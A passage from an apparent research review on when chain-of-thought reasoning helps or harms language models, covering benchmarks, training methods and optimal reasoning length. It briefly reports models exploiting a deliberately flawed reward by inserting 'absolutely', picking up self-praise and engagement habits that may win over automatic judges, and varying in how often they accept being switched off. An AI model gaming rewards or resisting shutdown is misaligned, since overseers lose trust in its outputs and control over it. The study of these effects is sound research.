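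### Tasks on which thinking makes people worse

People also do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested whether reasoning would harm models' performance on six such tasks from psychology.

Reasoning before the answer lowered accuracy on three of the tasks. In the first, the model saw strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar and had to judge whether new strings followed it too. The other two were recognising a face and learning categories that had exceptions. The largest drop, 36.3 points, was on the grammar task, but it came from comparing o1-preview with direct answers from GPT-4o, so differences in training may have contributed.

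On the other three tasks, reasoning makes people less accurate, but it had mixed effects on the models' answers or improved them. These tasks were noticing that two statements contradict each other, judging how far a glass must tilt before water reaches the rim, and choosing between options with many features. The last is hard for people partly because they can't keep all the features in mind, whereas a model can look back at the prompt. Human performance is therefore a useful hint only where the reason people fail also applies to a model. The models in this study are now two years old, so the results may differ for current ones.

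### Letters within words

A token often contains several letters, so simple questions about spelling can be hard for a model. Spelling a word out in a chain of thought might help. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) tested this with tasks such as counting characters, recognising palindromes and finding the longest string in a list. They ran two of their eight open models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, with reasoning both on and off.

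For Qwen3.6-27B, the effect on palindromes depended on how many solved examples were in the prompt:

| Solved examples | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

Judging from the published figures, with four examples, reasoning changed 55 of the 800 answers from right to wrong and corrected only 2. The model answered "yes" too rarely when reasoning was on. It recognised 90.8% of the real palindromes with reasoning off and 77.3% with it on, and it almost never accepted a false one in either mode. Every reply contained a readable answer, so the length limit doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

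Larni and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds variation to a task the model already does well, and that this does more harm than good. But reasoning helped when the model was given no examples, even though the task was about as easy. The examples may have led the model to answer quickly, since they seem to have shown only final answers. Comparing the length of the chains of thought with and without examples would be a simple way to check this.

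On other tasks, reasoning helped or made no difference. With four examples, it raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy in counting characters from 98% to 100%. Gemma4-31B scored the same with reasoning on and off on three of the four easiest tasks, and almost the same on the fourth. The reasoning may not have helped on the three tasks with identical scores, or the model may have hardly reasoned even with the setting on.

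DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 43% at finding the longest string with reasoning set to "off" and 99.8% with it on, but the model reasoned in both settings. The "off" setting also reduced the limit on its replies from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, so the lower score may partly reflect answers that were cut short.

The hardest task was to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, which a short program can do perfectly. The highest accuracy was 6.75%, from a reasoning model given four examples.

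### Judging sources

Sometimes a model identifies a problem while reasoning but doesn't account for it in its answer. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested models on a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps. In some versions, an analyst who disagreed with everyone else supported their estimate with impossible statistics. In one, the analyst claimed that a study of 2,400 accounts found that 75% of customers stayed, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. With that many accounts, the interval should be about 73.3% to 76.7%.

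Pradhan and Goley measured how closely a model followed the analyst. If $a$ is the analyst's figure, $c$ the average of the other sources and $\hat{y}$ the model's own estimate, the score is

$$\frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the analyst. When no other source agreed with the analyst, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Yet when it reviewed only the retention claim, it identified the flaw every time.

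In its chains of thought for the customer scenario, Opus questioned the impossible interval in only 15% of cases, and still endorsed the analyst in 65% of those. Sonnet 4.5 questioned it in 29% of cases and endorsed the analyst in about half of those. In one example, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%. Sonnet wrote that the interval was suspiciously narrow, but then settled on an estimate of 52% to 55%, which is a score of 0.82 to 0.91.

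Reasoning does not seem to cause this blind spot. Pradhan and Goley found the same pattern with reasoning on and off. They also looked for signs of the flaw in the internal activity of two open models before any reasoning began. The activity differed between valid and impossible statistics when the model saw the claim alone, but not when the claim was part of the conversation. The models could still have told the two apart by checking the numbers in writing, but they usually didn't.

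The researchers also tried telling the models what to check. A checklist naming the exact flaws helped three of the six models distinguish impossible statistics from valid ones, although the researchers conclude that it only made the models more sceptical of everything. With the checklist, Opus's score fell to 0.28 for impossible statistics and 0.50 for valid ones, widening the gap between them from 0.01 to 0.22. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 also distinguished the two much better than before, though both became more sceptical of valid statistics too. The checklist is impractical because a user would have to know the flaw in advance, but the result suggests that how a model uses its reasoning matters more than whether it reasons.

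### Whether one cause explains these results

None of the proposed causes explains the results on all of these tasks. For example, reasoning made most of the Qwen models better at obeying stated priorities, but it should have made them worse if it causes models to lose track of what the prompt requires.

A model with a high starting score has more room to fall than to improve, but reasoning can still move its score either way. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 93.9% to 98.5% on priorities, while Qwen3.6-27B fell from 95.2% to 88.6% on palindromes. Llama-3-8B started lower, meeting three quarters of the conditions on IFEval, and its score fell further than Qwen3.6-27B's.

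Small models lose accuracy when they reason before writing code, partly because some replies hit the length limit. This doesn't explain the palindrome results, and in the hidden-rule games a strict limit was one of the things that helped.

A more promising explanation is that a model adopts a wrong rule early and then builds on it. This implies that reasoning will lower accuracy where a model's habits don't suit the task and nothing later exposes the mistake. It fits the unnecessary arithmetic in the hidden-rule games, and it might also apply to LogiQA2, where quickly recognising the form of an argument seemed to work better than reasoning. But such an explanation is easy to apply once the results are known. A proper test would use it to predict which of a set of new tasks reasoning will harm, then run one hybrid model on them with and without reasoning. Most of the large losses so far come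 from older models or from comparisons between different models. When recent models are compared with themselves, the clearest loss is Qwen3.6-27B's on palindromes, which appeared only when the prompt contained examples.

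## Open-ended conversation and writing

For requests such as a letter of complaint, a meal plan or a poem, most of the evidence on reasoning comes from automatic judges. On AlpacaEval, a model replies to 805 requests, and the judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. By this measure, asking an ordinary chat model to reason first can make its replies much worse, while training it to reason makes them somewhat better.

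### Asking an ordinary chat model to think first

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered directly, it won 24.9% of the AlpacaEval comparisons in *Thinking LLMs*. It won 17.3% when prompted to write down its thought process before responding, and 16.4% when given a more specific prompt to write a draft and evaluate it before the final reply.

Larger models can also do worse when they plan before answering. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan its response first. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0% to 21.8%. On WildBench, which scores replies to real user requests from −100 to 100, its score fell from 16.3 to −14.5.

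Planning probably hurt these models because developers had trained them to write a good reply straight after the request, with little practice in writing a plan and then using it. Planning does not always hurt, though. It barely changed the average score in Sprague and colleagues' test on BiGGen Bench.

### Thought Preference Optimization

*Thinking LLMs* introduces a way to give a model this practice, called Thought Preference Optimization. It works as follows:

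1. The model receives an instruction and a prompt to write its thoughts before its response. It does this eight times, producing eight different outputs.
2. A program removes the thoughts, and a judge model scores only the responses.
3. The program pairs the output that had the best response with the one that had the worst. Both outputs in the pair include their thoughts.
4. Training makes the better output more likely and the worse one less likely.
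5. The updated model starts again with 5,000 new instructions, for up to four rounds.

The researchers hid the thoughts from the judge partly because no available judge could evaluate them. It is also unclear whether thoughts that look good to a person would help a model. The method therefore needs only a way to tell which responses are better, not examples of good thinking.

Step 4 uses an algorithm called direct preference optimization. Let $x$ be the instruction, $y^+$ the better output and $y^-$ the worse one. If $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen earlier copy, training minimises

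$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the result responds to the difference in brackets. That difference grows when the model's probability of the better output, relative to the frozen copy's, increases more than that of the worse output. Because $y^+$ includes the thoughts, training also reinforces the thoughts that preceded the better response.

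These are the best scores before and after training, as percentages of comparisons won. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder requests.

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, direct answer | 24.9 | 20.6 |
| Before training, with a thought prompt | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| After training, direct answer | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| After training, with thoughts | 52.5 | 37.3 |

The third row comes from a model trained in the same way but without thoughts. That model gained 23.5 points by learning only to answer directly, so thinking added just 4.1 points of the 27.6-point rise from 24.9% to 52.5%.

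Even this smaller gain depends on which models one compares. The table shows each model's best round, but in the final round the AlpacaEval gap was 2.4 points. The researchers also tried four combinations of judge, training instructions and thought prompt. The best thinking model beat the best direct model on AlpacaEval in all four, but on Arena-Hard in only two. In one of the other two, the thinking model's Arena-Hard score fell to 24.3% by the final round, while the direct model's rose to 33.2%.

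To see which kinds of requests benefited, the researchers sorted new instructions into 20 categories of 200 each and had GPT-4 compare the two trained models' answers. The thinking model did well in research and mathematics, and also in some categories that people don't usually associate with reasoning, including marketing, health, and language and translation. But the ranking of the categories varied a lot with the judge and the thought prompt. Mathematics, language and translation, and reasoning problems were among the few that improved consistently.

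The gain in mathematics is surprising, because accuracy on GSM8K fell. The model trained to write and evaluate a draft solved 70.6% of the problems, down from 79.2% before training. Models trained with the more general thought prompt stayed at about 78%, as did a trained direct model. The drop was much larger when the researchers asked for only the final number. The direct model fell from 69.7% to 51.3%, and the thinking models scored between 10.2% and 43.4%. Only 2.2% of the training instructions involved mathematics, which probably explains much of the decline. GPT-4 judged different problems, but the contrast is a reason to doubt that the replies a judge prefers are also more accurate.

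One published example shows how this can happen. A user asked which dog breed is the smallest. The model drafted a reply naming the Chihuahua, with an average height of 15 to 23 cm, then revised it to add interesting facts and make it more engaging. According to the final reply, exceptional Chihuahuas are as short as 25 cm, which is taller than the average in the draft.

### Reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking

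Bhaskar and colleagues combined RLHF with the kind of training that produced DeepSeek-R1, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Let $x$ be the request, $z$ the chain of thought, $y$ the reply, $y^*$ the known correct answer and $r$ the reward model's score. Each method adjusts the model $\pi$ to maximise the average of a different reward:

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| RLHF | $\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$ |
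| Verifiable rewards | $\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big]$ |
| Model-rewarded thinking | $\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$ |

The term $\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Model-rewarded thinking replaces this check with a reward model, so it also works for requests that have no known answer. As in Thought Preference Optimization, the reward model scores only the reply. When the researchers had it score the chain of thought as well, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4.

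The researchers trained both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models first learned to imitate about 6,000 replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, each preceded by a written plan. They then went through reinforcement learning on about 7,500 real user requests, using the same algorithm as DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also trained a matching version of each model without thinking. It learned from the same Gemini replies with the plans removed, then went through reinforcement learning with the same requests, reward model and algorithm.

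The results below show the score without thinking, then with it. The chat column averages AlpacaEval, WildBench and a newer version of Arena-Hard.

| Starting model | Chat | Story writing | Facts, including obscure ones (PopQA) | Exact instructions (IFBench) | Academic subjects (MMLU-Redux) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.1 → 35.4 | 84.2 → 80.9 | 24.5 → 30.3 | 17.7 → 15.6 | 61.2 → 61.7 |
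| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 → 34.7 | 60.9 → 65.7 | 24.4 → 22.8 | 19.7 → 21.8 | 72.8 → 67.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35.8 → 44.0 | 83.6 → 84.3 | 31.8 → 34.0 | 21.1 → 22.1 | 71.7 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 → 39.2 | 72.6 → 75.6 | 21.9 → 22.5 | 17.0 → 20.1 | 73.1 → 71.5 |

Thinking improved the chat average for every starting model by 3.3 to 8.2 points, though the researchers summarize the gain as 3 to 7. Results on the other measures were mixed. Thinking lowered scores on academic subjects for three of the four models, and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on story writing and instruction following.

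On IFEval, which tests whether replies meet simple conditions such as a ban on commas, thinking lowered the scores of both instruction-tuned models by 3 to 4 points. The training itself lowered scores more. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct met 75.6% of the conditions before this training, 61.2% after training without thinking, and 57.1% after training with it. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which is poor at detecting whether a reply follows such rules and so can't reward replies that do.

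The imitation stage was enough to make thinking useful. Before any reinforcement learning, the models that had learned to plan led the matching models on the chat average by 0.9 to 6.8 points. This supports the idea that thought prompts do harm because the model lacks practice at thinking. Thinking also helped without Gemini's example plans. The researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained models, with only a template to tell them to think. The template lowered Qwen2.5-7B's chat average by 1 point before training, but thinking put it 5.5 points ahead afterwards.

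The training method can matter more than whether the model thinks before answering. Among models trained from the same version of Llama-3.1-8B, the one trained with Thought Preference Optimization had a chat average of 27.0. The one trained with model-rewarded thinking scored 35.4, and its matching model that wrote no thoughts scored 32.1, still higher than the Thought Preference Optimization model.

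### Learning to reason only about mathematics

Training a model to reason about mathematics and code seems to do little to improve its conversation. On WildBench, Bhaskar and colleagues found that a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored −10.2, slightly below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's −7.0. Three reasoning models from the Qwen family scored −29.8, 4.9 and 15.8, all below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 22.2.

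These models also differ in how much practice they had at chatting, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning made their replies worse. A more controlled experiment started from the Llama-3.1-8B model that had learned to plan from Gemini's examples. The researchers gave it the same number of reinforcement learning steps on different mixtures of requests, with thinking on throughout:

| Reinforcement learning on | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | WildBench |
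|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |

Training on mathematics left chat performance almost unchanged, and training on chat barely improved mathematics. Training on a mixture of the two improved both, although it included only about half as much chat training and its AlpacaEval score was well below that of chat training alone. These results suggest that a model learns to use its reasoning for particular kinds of task, so a large gain in mathematics is weak evidence that the same model will write a better email after reasoning.

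### Why reasoning adds so little to writing

Hybrid models show how large the difference can be. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Write*, tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off, using two writing benchmarks and two sets of mathematics problems:

| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| HelloBench (long texts) | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| MATH-500 | 86.8 | 96.4 |
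| AIME 2025 | 20.9 | 67.3 |

The gains on writing were also less than a point in comparisons of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and of the reasoning version of a larger Qwen3 model with its instruction-tuned version. A point on a judge's scale isn't the same as a percentage point of accuracy, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. But the writing tests still had room for higher scores, since GPT-5 scored 85.9 on WritingBench.

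To find out why, Liu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify the steps in the models' chains of thought. In mathematics, the models often checked a result or abandoned an approach that wasn't working, and these steps helped them reach the right answer. When writing, they mostly divided the task into parts and planned each one, and they rarely checked or revised their work.

The researchers reasoned that some faults in a piece of writing, such as repetition, a factual error or a missing part of the request, can be found and fixed even though the piece has no single correct version. To produce examples of this, they had one model write a draft and another score it against a list of criteria and give feedback. The first model then restated the feedback as if it had found the problems itself, and revised the draft. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised the score. Training on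 about 3,000 of these examples taught Qwen3-8B to criticise and revise its own work while reasoning.

Reinforcement learning on another 5,000 requests then rewarded both the reply and the way the model had revised it. The reply score $R_a$ was 1 if a judge preferred the reply to a reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Each criticism in the chain of thought scored +1 if it identified a real problem, suggested a suitable change and led to that change in the final reply. Otherwise it scored −1. With $R_p$ as the average of these scores, the total reward was

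$$R = \begin{cases}\alpha R_a + (1-\alpha)R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0\\ R_a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose that $\alpha$ is one half, the reply beats the reference, and two of its three criticisms are sound. Then $R_p$ is one third and the total is about 0.67. The model therefore gains nothing from criticising its work for show, because an unnecessary criticism lowers the reward. This reward also shortened the chains of thought by about 20% compared with rewarding only the reply.

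The scores on WritingBench show where the improvement came from:

| Qwen3-8B after | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No further training | 71.8 |
| Imitating only the revised replies | 76.7 |
| Imitating the reasoning of a larger Qwen3 model | 78.8 |
| Imitating the revised replies and the reasoning behind them | 80.7 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 83.8 |

Imitating better replies accounts for 4.9 points of the gain, and including the reasoning that led to them adds another 4.0. This is reasonable evidence that learning to revise is more useful than learning only from the finished text. The comparison doesn't quite measure the benefit of reasoning before the answer, because the rows come from separately trained models. Switching reasoning off in the final model would show how much its replies still depend on the revisions.

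Only a minority of the useful revisions corrected clear errors. On WritingBench, 19.9% fixed facts or logic, and 10.5% made the text follow the request. The other 69.6% improved general quality, such as clarity and depth, where the judge's rating depends more on taste.

### Whether judges prefer better answers or a certain style

Automatic judges measured most of these gains, and the training also used reward models or judges. If training and evaluation reward the same style, a model could learn it and score higher without becoming more useful to people.

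The studies controlled for the judges' preference for length fairly well. The length penalty in *Thinking LLMs* kept both models' replies from growing much. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, replies grew by an average of 170 words with thinking and 166 without, so length can't explain why the thinking model won. Their version of Arena-Hard also corrects for style, and WildBench gives the judge a checklist for each request.

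Other habits are harder to rule out. Bhaskar and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning changed their two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. It added an average of 6.8 bullet points per reply to the model without thinking and 3.1 to the thinking model. The share of replies in which the model praised its own answer, for example by calling it comprehensive, rose by 21.7 percentage points with thinking and 11.4 without. The share ending with an offer designed to keep the conversation going rose by 23.2 points with thinking and 17.6 without. If judges like these habits, the habits could account for part of the gain.

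In another test, the researchers deliberately flawed the reward by adding a bonus for any reply that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, the word appeared in 96% of the thinking model's replies and 19% of the other model's. By step 100, both were at about 95%. Thinking may therefore help a model discover what earns a higher reward, whether or not that makes the reply better.

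A small blind human evaluation supports the judges' findings. For 50 WildBench requests, people ranked replies from the thinking model, the matching model without thinking, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They ranked the thinking model's reply above the matching model's 62% of the time. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven by chance about one time in eight.

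People and judges disagreed much more about fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used 20 story premises, mostly from an online writing forum, to make 60 pairs of short stories. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model and one from a counterpart without that training. Seven students of English or psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story, and chose the one they preferred. An automatic judge rated each story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and narrative complexity, and the story with the higher average won. The reasoning model's share was:

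| Pair | Readers' votes | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (default reasoning) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

Readers showed no statistically significant preference within any pair of models. Any two readers chose the same story only about 52% of the time. Each reader was fairly consistent about which qualities mattered, but those qualities differed from reader to reader, so the disagreement wasn't simply carelessness. One reader chose the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs, and another in 37%.

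The judge preferred the reasoning models in almost every pair, but its ratings favoured them by an average of only 0.41 points out of 5, so the share of wins makes the difference look larger than it was. The small margin doesn't explain why the judge chose DeepSeek-R1 in 19 of 20 pairs when readers leaned the other way. The judge had agreed moderately well with people on an earlier set of stories, but those stories differed more in quality. Good results on an older test therefore don't guarantee that a judge will be reliable on stories from recent models.

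Style seems to be part of the reason. The judge gave higher ratings to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length, so the judge must also have responded to something else.

The result weakens the evidence from *R2-Write* more than that from Bhaskar and colleagues, whose findings had some support from human readers. It doesn't settle whether reasoning improves stories, because the paired models differ in their training, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o probably differ in many other ways. The researchers wanted to study the effect of training, so they didn't compare one model with its reasoning on and off, which is the comparison that matters to someone choosing a setting. The study's closest evidence comes from GPT-5's two settings, which share weights. With about 1.5 times as much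 reasoning, GPT-5's share of readers' votes was 2.9 points higher, but the study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more.

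## How long to reason, and when to answer directly

Lengthening a chain of thought can raise accuracy up to a point and then lower it. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but gives the model more chances to make a mistake. The best length depends on the question and the model, and for some questions a direct answer is just as good.

### A formula for the best length

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, expressed this trade-off mathematically. Suppose a problem needs $T$ operations, such as additions, and the model spreads them evenly over $N$ steps. At each step it can go wrong in two ways. It can pick the wrong piece of work to do next, with a probability $\sigma$ that grows with $T$. It can also pick the right piece and get it wrong, with probability $T/(NM)$, where $M$ is the largest number of operations the model can do in one step. The chance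 of a correct final answer is then

$$A(N) = \alpha\left[(1-\sigma)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. If every step had the same fixed chance of error, adding steps could only do harm. Here, smaller steps are also safer, so adding steps helps at first. Eventually the harm outweighs the benefit, because $\sigma$ stays the same however small the steps are.

The best number of steps is

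$$N^* = \frac{T}{M}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+1}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\!\left(-\frac{1-\sigma}{e}\right)$$

where $W_{-1}$ is a branch of the Lambert function, which solves $we^w = x$ for $w$. When $\sigma$ is small, $N^*$ is roughly $T/(M\sqrt{2\sigma})$.

For example, suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, that $\sigma$ is 0.5%, and that the model would get the work wrong half the time if it did it all in one step, so $T/M$ is 0.5. The formula gives:

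| Steps | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 56% | 58% | 55% | 37% |

The best number of steps is 5, but anything from 2 to 20 does nearly as well. For a model twice as strong, the best number falls to 3. For a problem twice as hard, which also doubles $\sigma$, it rises to 8, and even with 8 steps the model is right only 32% of the time.

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions on small networks that they trained to add long lists of numbers. They controlled the number of steps with a marker in the prompt that set how many additions the network did in each one. On the hardest sums, the best number of steps was 20 for a network with five layers and 7 for one with nine. On the easiest sums, it was 4 for the five-layer network and 2 for the nine-layer one. A small network trained only on solutions of the best length also outperformed a larger network trained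 on solutions of random length.

Their evidence from chat models is more limited. They took 30 hard algebra questions and sampled 60 answers to each from four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy peaked at 14 reasoning steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and at 4 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Other researchers have found similar patterns. In *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025), the best length for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose steadily from school word problems through five levels of competition mathematics, and stronger models settled on shorter reasoning. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy peaks at some reasoning length across ten reasoning tasks and a range of models.

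The formula assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, although models trained to reason often do. It also leaves out the possibility, raised in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (2026), that a model loses track of its earlier results as the chain grows. That paper proves, within an extended version of the formula, that repeating those results later in the chain raises the peak accuracy and moves the peak to a longer chain. The best length therefore depends partly on how the model reasons. It can also be hard to find in practice. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts a best length, but found no clear one for its hardest group of AIME problems.

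### Whether length causes the mistakes

Longer answers are often wrong because models reason longer on hard questions. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens on easy questions and gets 90% right, and writes 5,000 on hard ones and gets 40% right. Its longer answers are less accurate, but limiting it to 500 tokens on the hard questions might reduce its accuracy on them to 20%.

This can also make a method for shortening answers look better than it is. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) describes training a model to prefer shorter answers. Most of the reduction in length came from wrong answers, which had been much longer to begin with.

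Comparing attempts at the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the attempt with the shortest chain of thought beat a randomly chosen one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points on mathematics. The longest attempt did worse than a random one by 5.4 to 18.8 points. Someone who samples several answers can therefore choose the one with the shortest chain. But the result doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model that makes a mistake early may write more while trying to recover.

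To find out whether length itself matters, researchers have to set it themselves. For this reason, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) changed its experimental plan before any data were collected, replacing the number of steps the model happened to write with a randomly assigned length of reasoning. Length may also be a proxy for something else. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) argues that the content of the steps matters, rather than their token count.

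### Tasks on which more reasoning does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which nine reasoning models did worse when they reasoned for longer. In one test, they asked the models for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let the models choose how much to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked the answers by length.

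Their simplest task was counting. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and ask how many fruits you have. The answer was always 2. They also used logic puzzles in which the model works out from clues who has which position or property. These were some of the results as reasoning got longer:

| Task | Researchers asked for more reasoning | Model chose the length |
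|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%; DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed | Opus 4 fell by a similar amount; R1 fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to about 80%; OpenAI's o3 improved | Opus 4 fell by less; R1 hardly changed |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4 rose, fell and recovered; most changes for o3 could be chance | All three fell |

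Opus 4's losses on the counting task are good evidence that extra reasoning can do harm, because they appeared in both tests. In its chains of thought, the model often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. R1's 40-point drop and the consistent losses on logic puzzles are weaker evidence, since both disappeared when the researchers asked for the extra reasoning. The longest attempts at the puzzles contained a lot of second-guessing, which could be a result of being stuck as well as a cause of mistakes. However, asking for more reasoning only modestly increased its length, so that test may have missed some real harm.

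Familiar wording can also mislead a model. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one, a room of people had a 50.7% chance that two shared a birthday, and the question was how many rooms there were. Models treated it as the birthday paradox and tried to apply that solution. Adding distractions often improved accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because the distractions made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

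In another task, the models predicted students' grades from details of their daily lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation with real grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, and became less accurate. Including other students' details and grades in the prompt largely fixed this.

The researchers designed these tasks to expose failures, and the models they tested are now more than a year old. On standard sets of arithmetic problems, the same models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer. The results justify testing long reasoning on prompts full of irrelevant material, but not expecting it to reduce accuracy on every task.

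More reasoning can also change answers to questions that have no correct answer. When Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off, the share of answers that accepted it fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 as reasoning got longer, but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of their other safety tests showed no clear trend.

### Skipping the reasoning block

A model trained to reason can often solve a problem without its separate block of reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) tested this by filling the block with a statement that the thinking was finished, then letting the model continue. The model could still write out its working in the reply, as many hybrid models can when reasoning is set to "off", so the test compared long reasoning with short reasoning.

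With no limit on length, skipping the reasoning block lowered accuracy on most of the tests. The exceptions were two sets of theorem-proving problems, on which the model did equally well without the block and used 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. The researchers then limited both modes to similar numbers of tokens. For a single answer, skipping the block was better at low limits and worse at high ones, except on a set of programming problems, where reasoning first was better even at low limits. When the model had several attempts and only one had to be right, skipping the block was better at every limit.

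A low limit is hard on a model that has learned to reason at length, because it may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) shows how much this can matter. Skywork-R1V3 is an open model that handles text and images, and its developers tested it on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures:

| Limit on tokens | No reasoning block | 1,024 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
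|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.9% | 61.6% | 67.7% | 72.3% | 75.2% | 76.0% |

Reasoning therefore lowered the score by 7.3 points at the lowest limit and raised it by 7.1 at the highest. Someone who can't allow this model about 4,000 tokens per answer would do better to turn its reasoning off.

One long attempt seems more likely to beat several short ones when the model has learned to use the extra length. In *L1* (2025), which trained models to reason for a requested length, longer reasoning almost always beat a vote among several attempts that used the same number of tokens. But in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), making a model continue past its natural stopping point sometimes lowered accuracy, while using the same number of tokens for separate attempts maintained or raised it.

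Training can also improve the answers a model gives without the block. Lai and Nissim (2026), in *TACLer*, took a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They trained it on mathematics in both modes, adding harder problems as it improved. The percentages of problems solved without and then with the block were:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
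| MATH-500 | 67.8 → 81.2 | 88.2 → 88.4 |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 48.6 → 60.8 | 72.7 → 74.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 14.8 → 27.7 | 39.6 → 42.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3 → 21.5 | 27.9 → 30.8 |

The gap almost closed, but the two kinds of reply also became nearly equal in length. On AIME 2024, replies without the block grew from 4,689 tokens to 6,056, and replies with it shrank from 12,306 to 6,868. The model still reasoned in both modes, but had learned to do so at a more suitable length. This fits a claim by Wu and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their paper, that reinforcement learning adjusts the length of reasoning to suit the model and the task.

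### A high cost for little accuracy

Reasoning can take much longer without making answers noticeably more accurate. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, had three open models imitate 500 people from a long-running German household survey. Each model saw some of a person's answers and predicted their answers to 183 other questions. Predictions on a numerical scale earned partial credit for being close.

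Reasoning changed each model's accuracy by less than 2 points, averaged over different ways of presenting the person's answers, but it made predictions 3 times slower for Ministral 3, 5 times slower for Gemma 4 and 21 times slower for Qwen 3. For someone who only wants accurate individual predictions, reasoning isn't worth the extra time.

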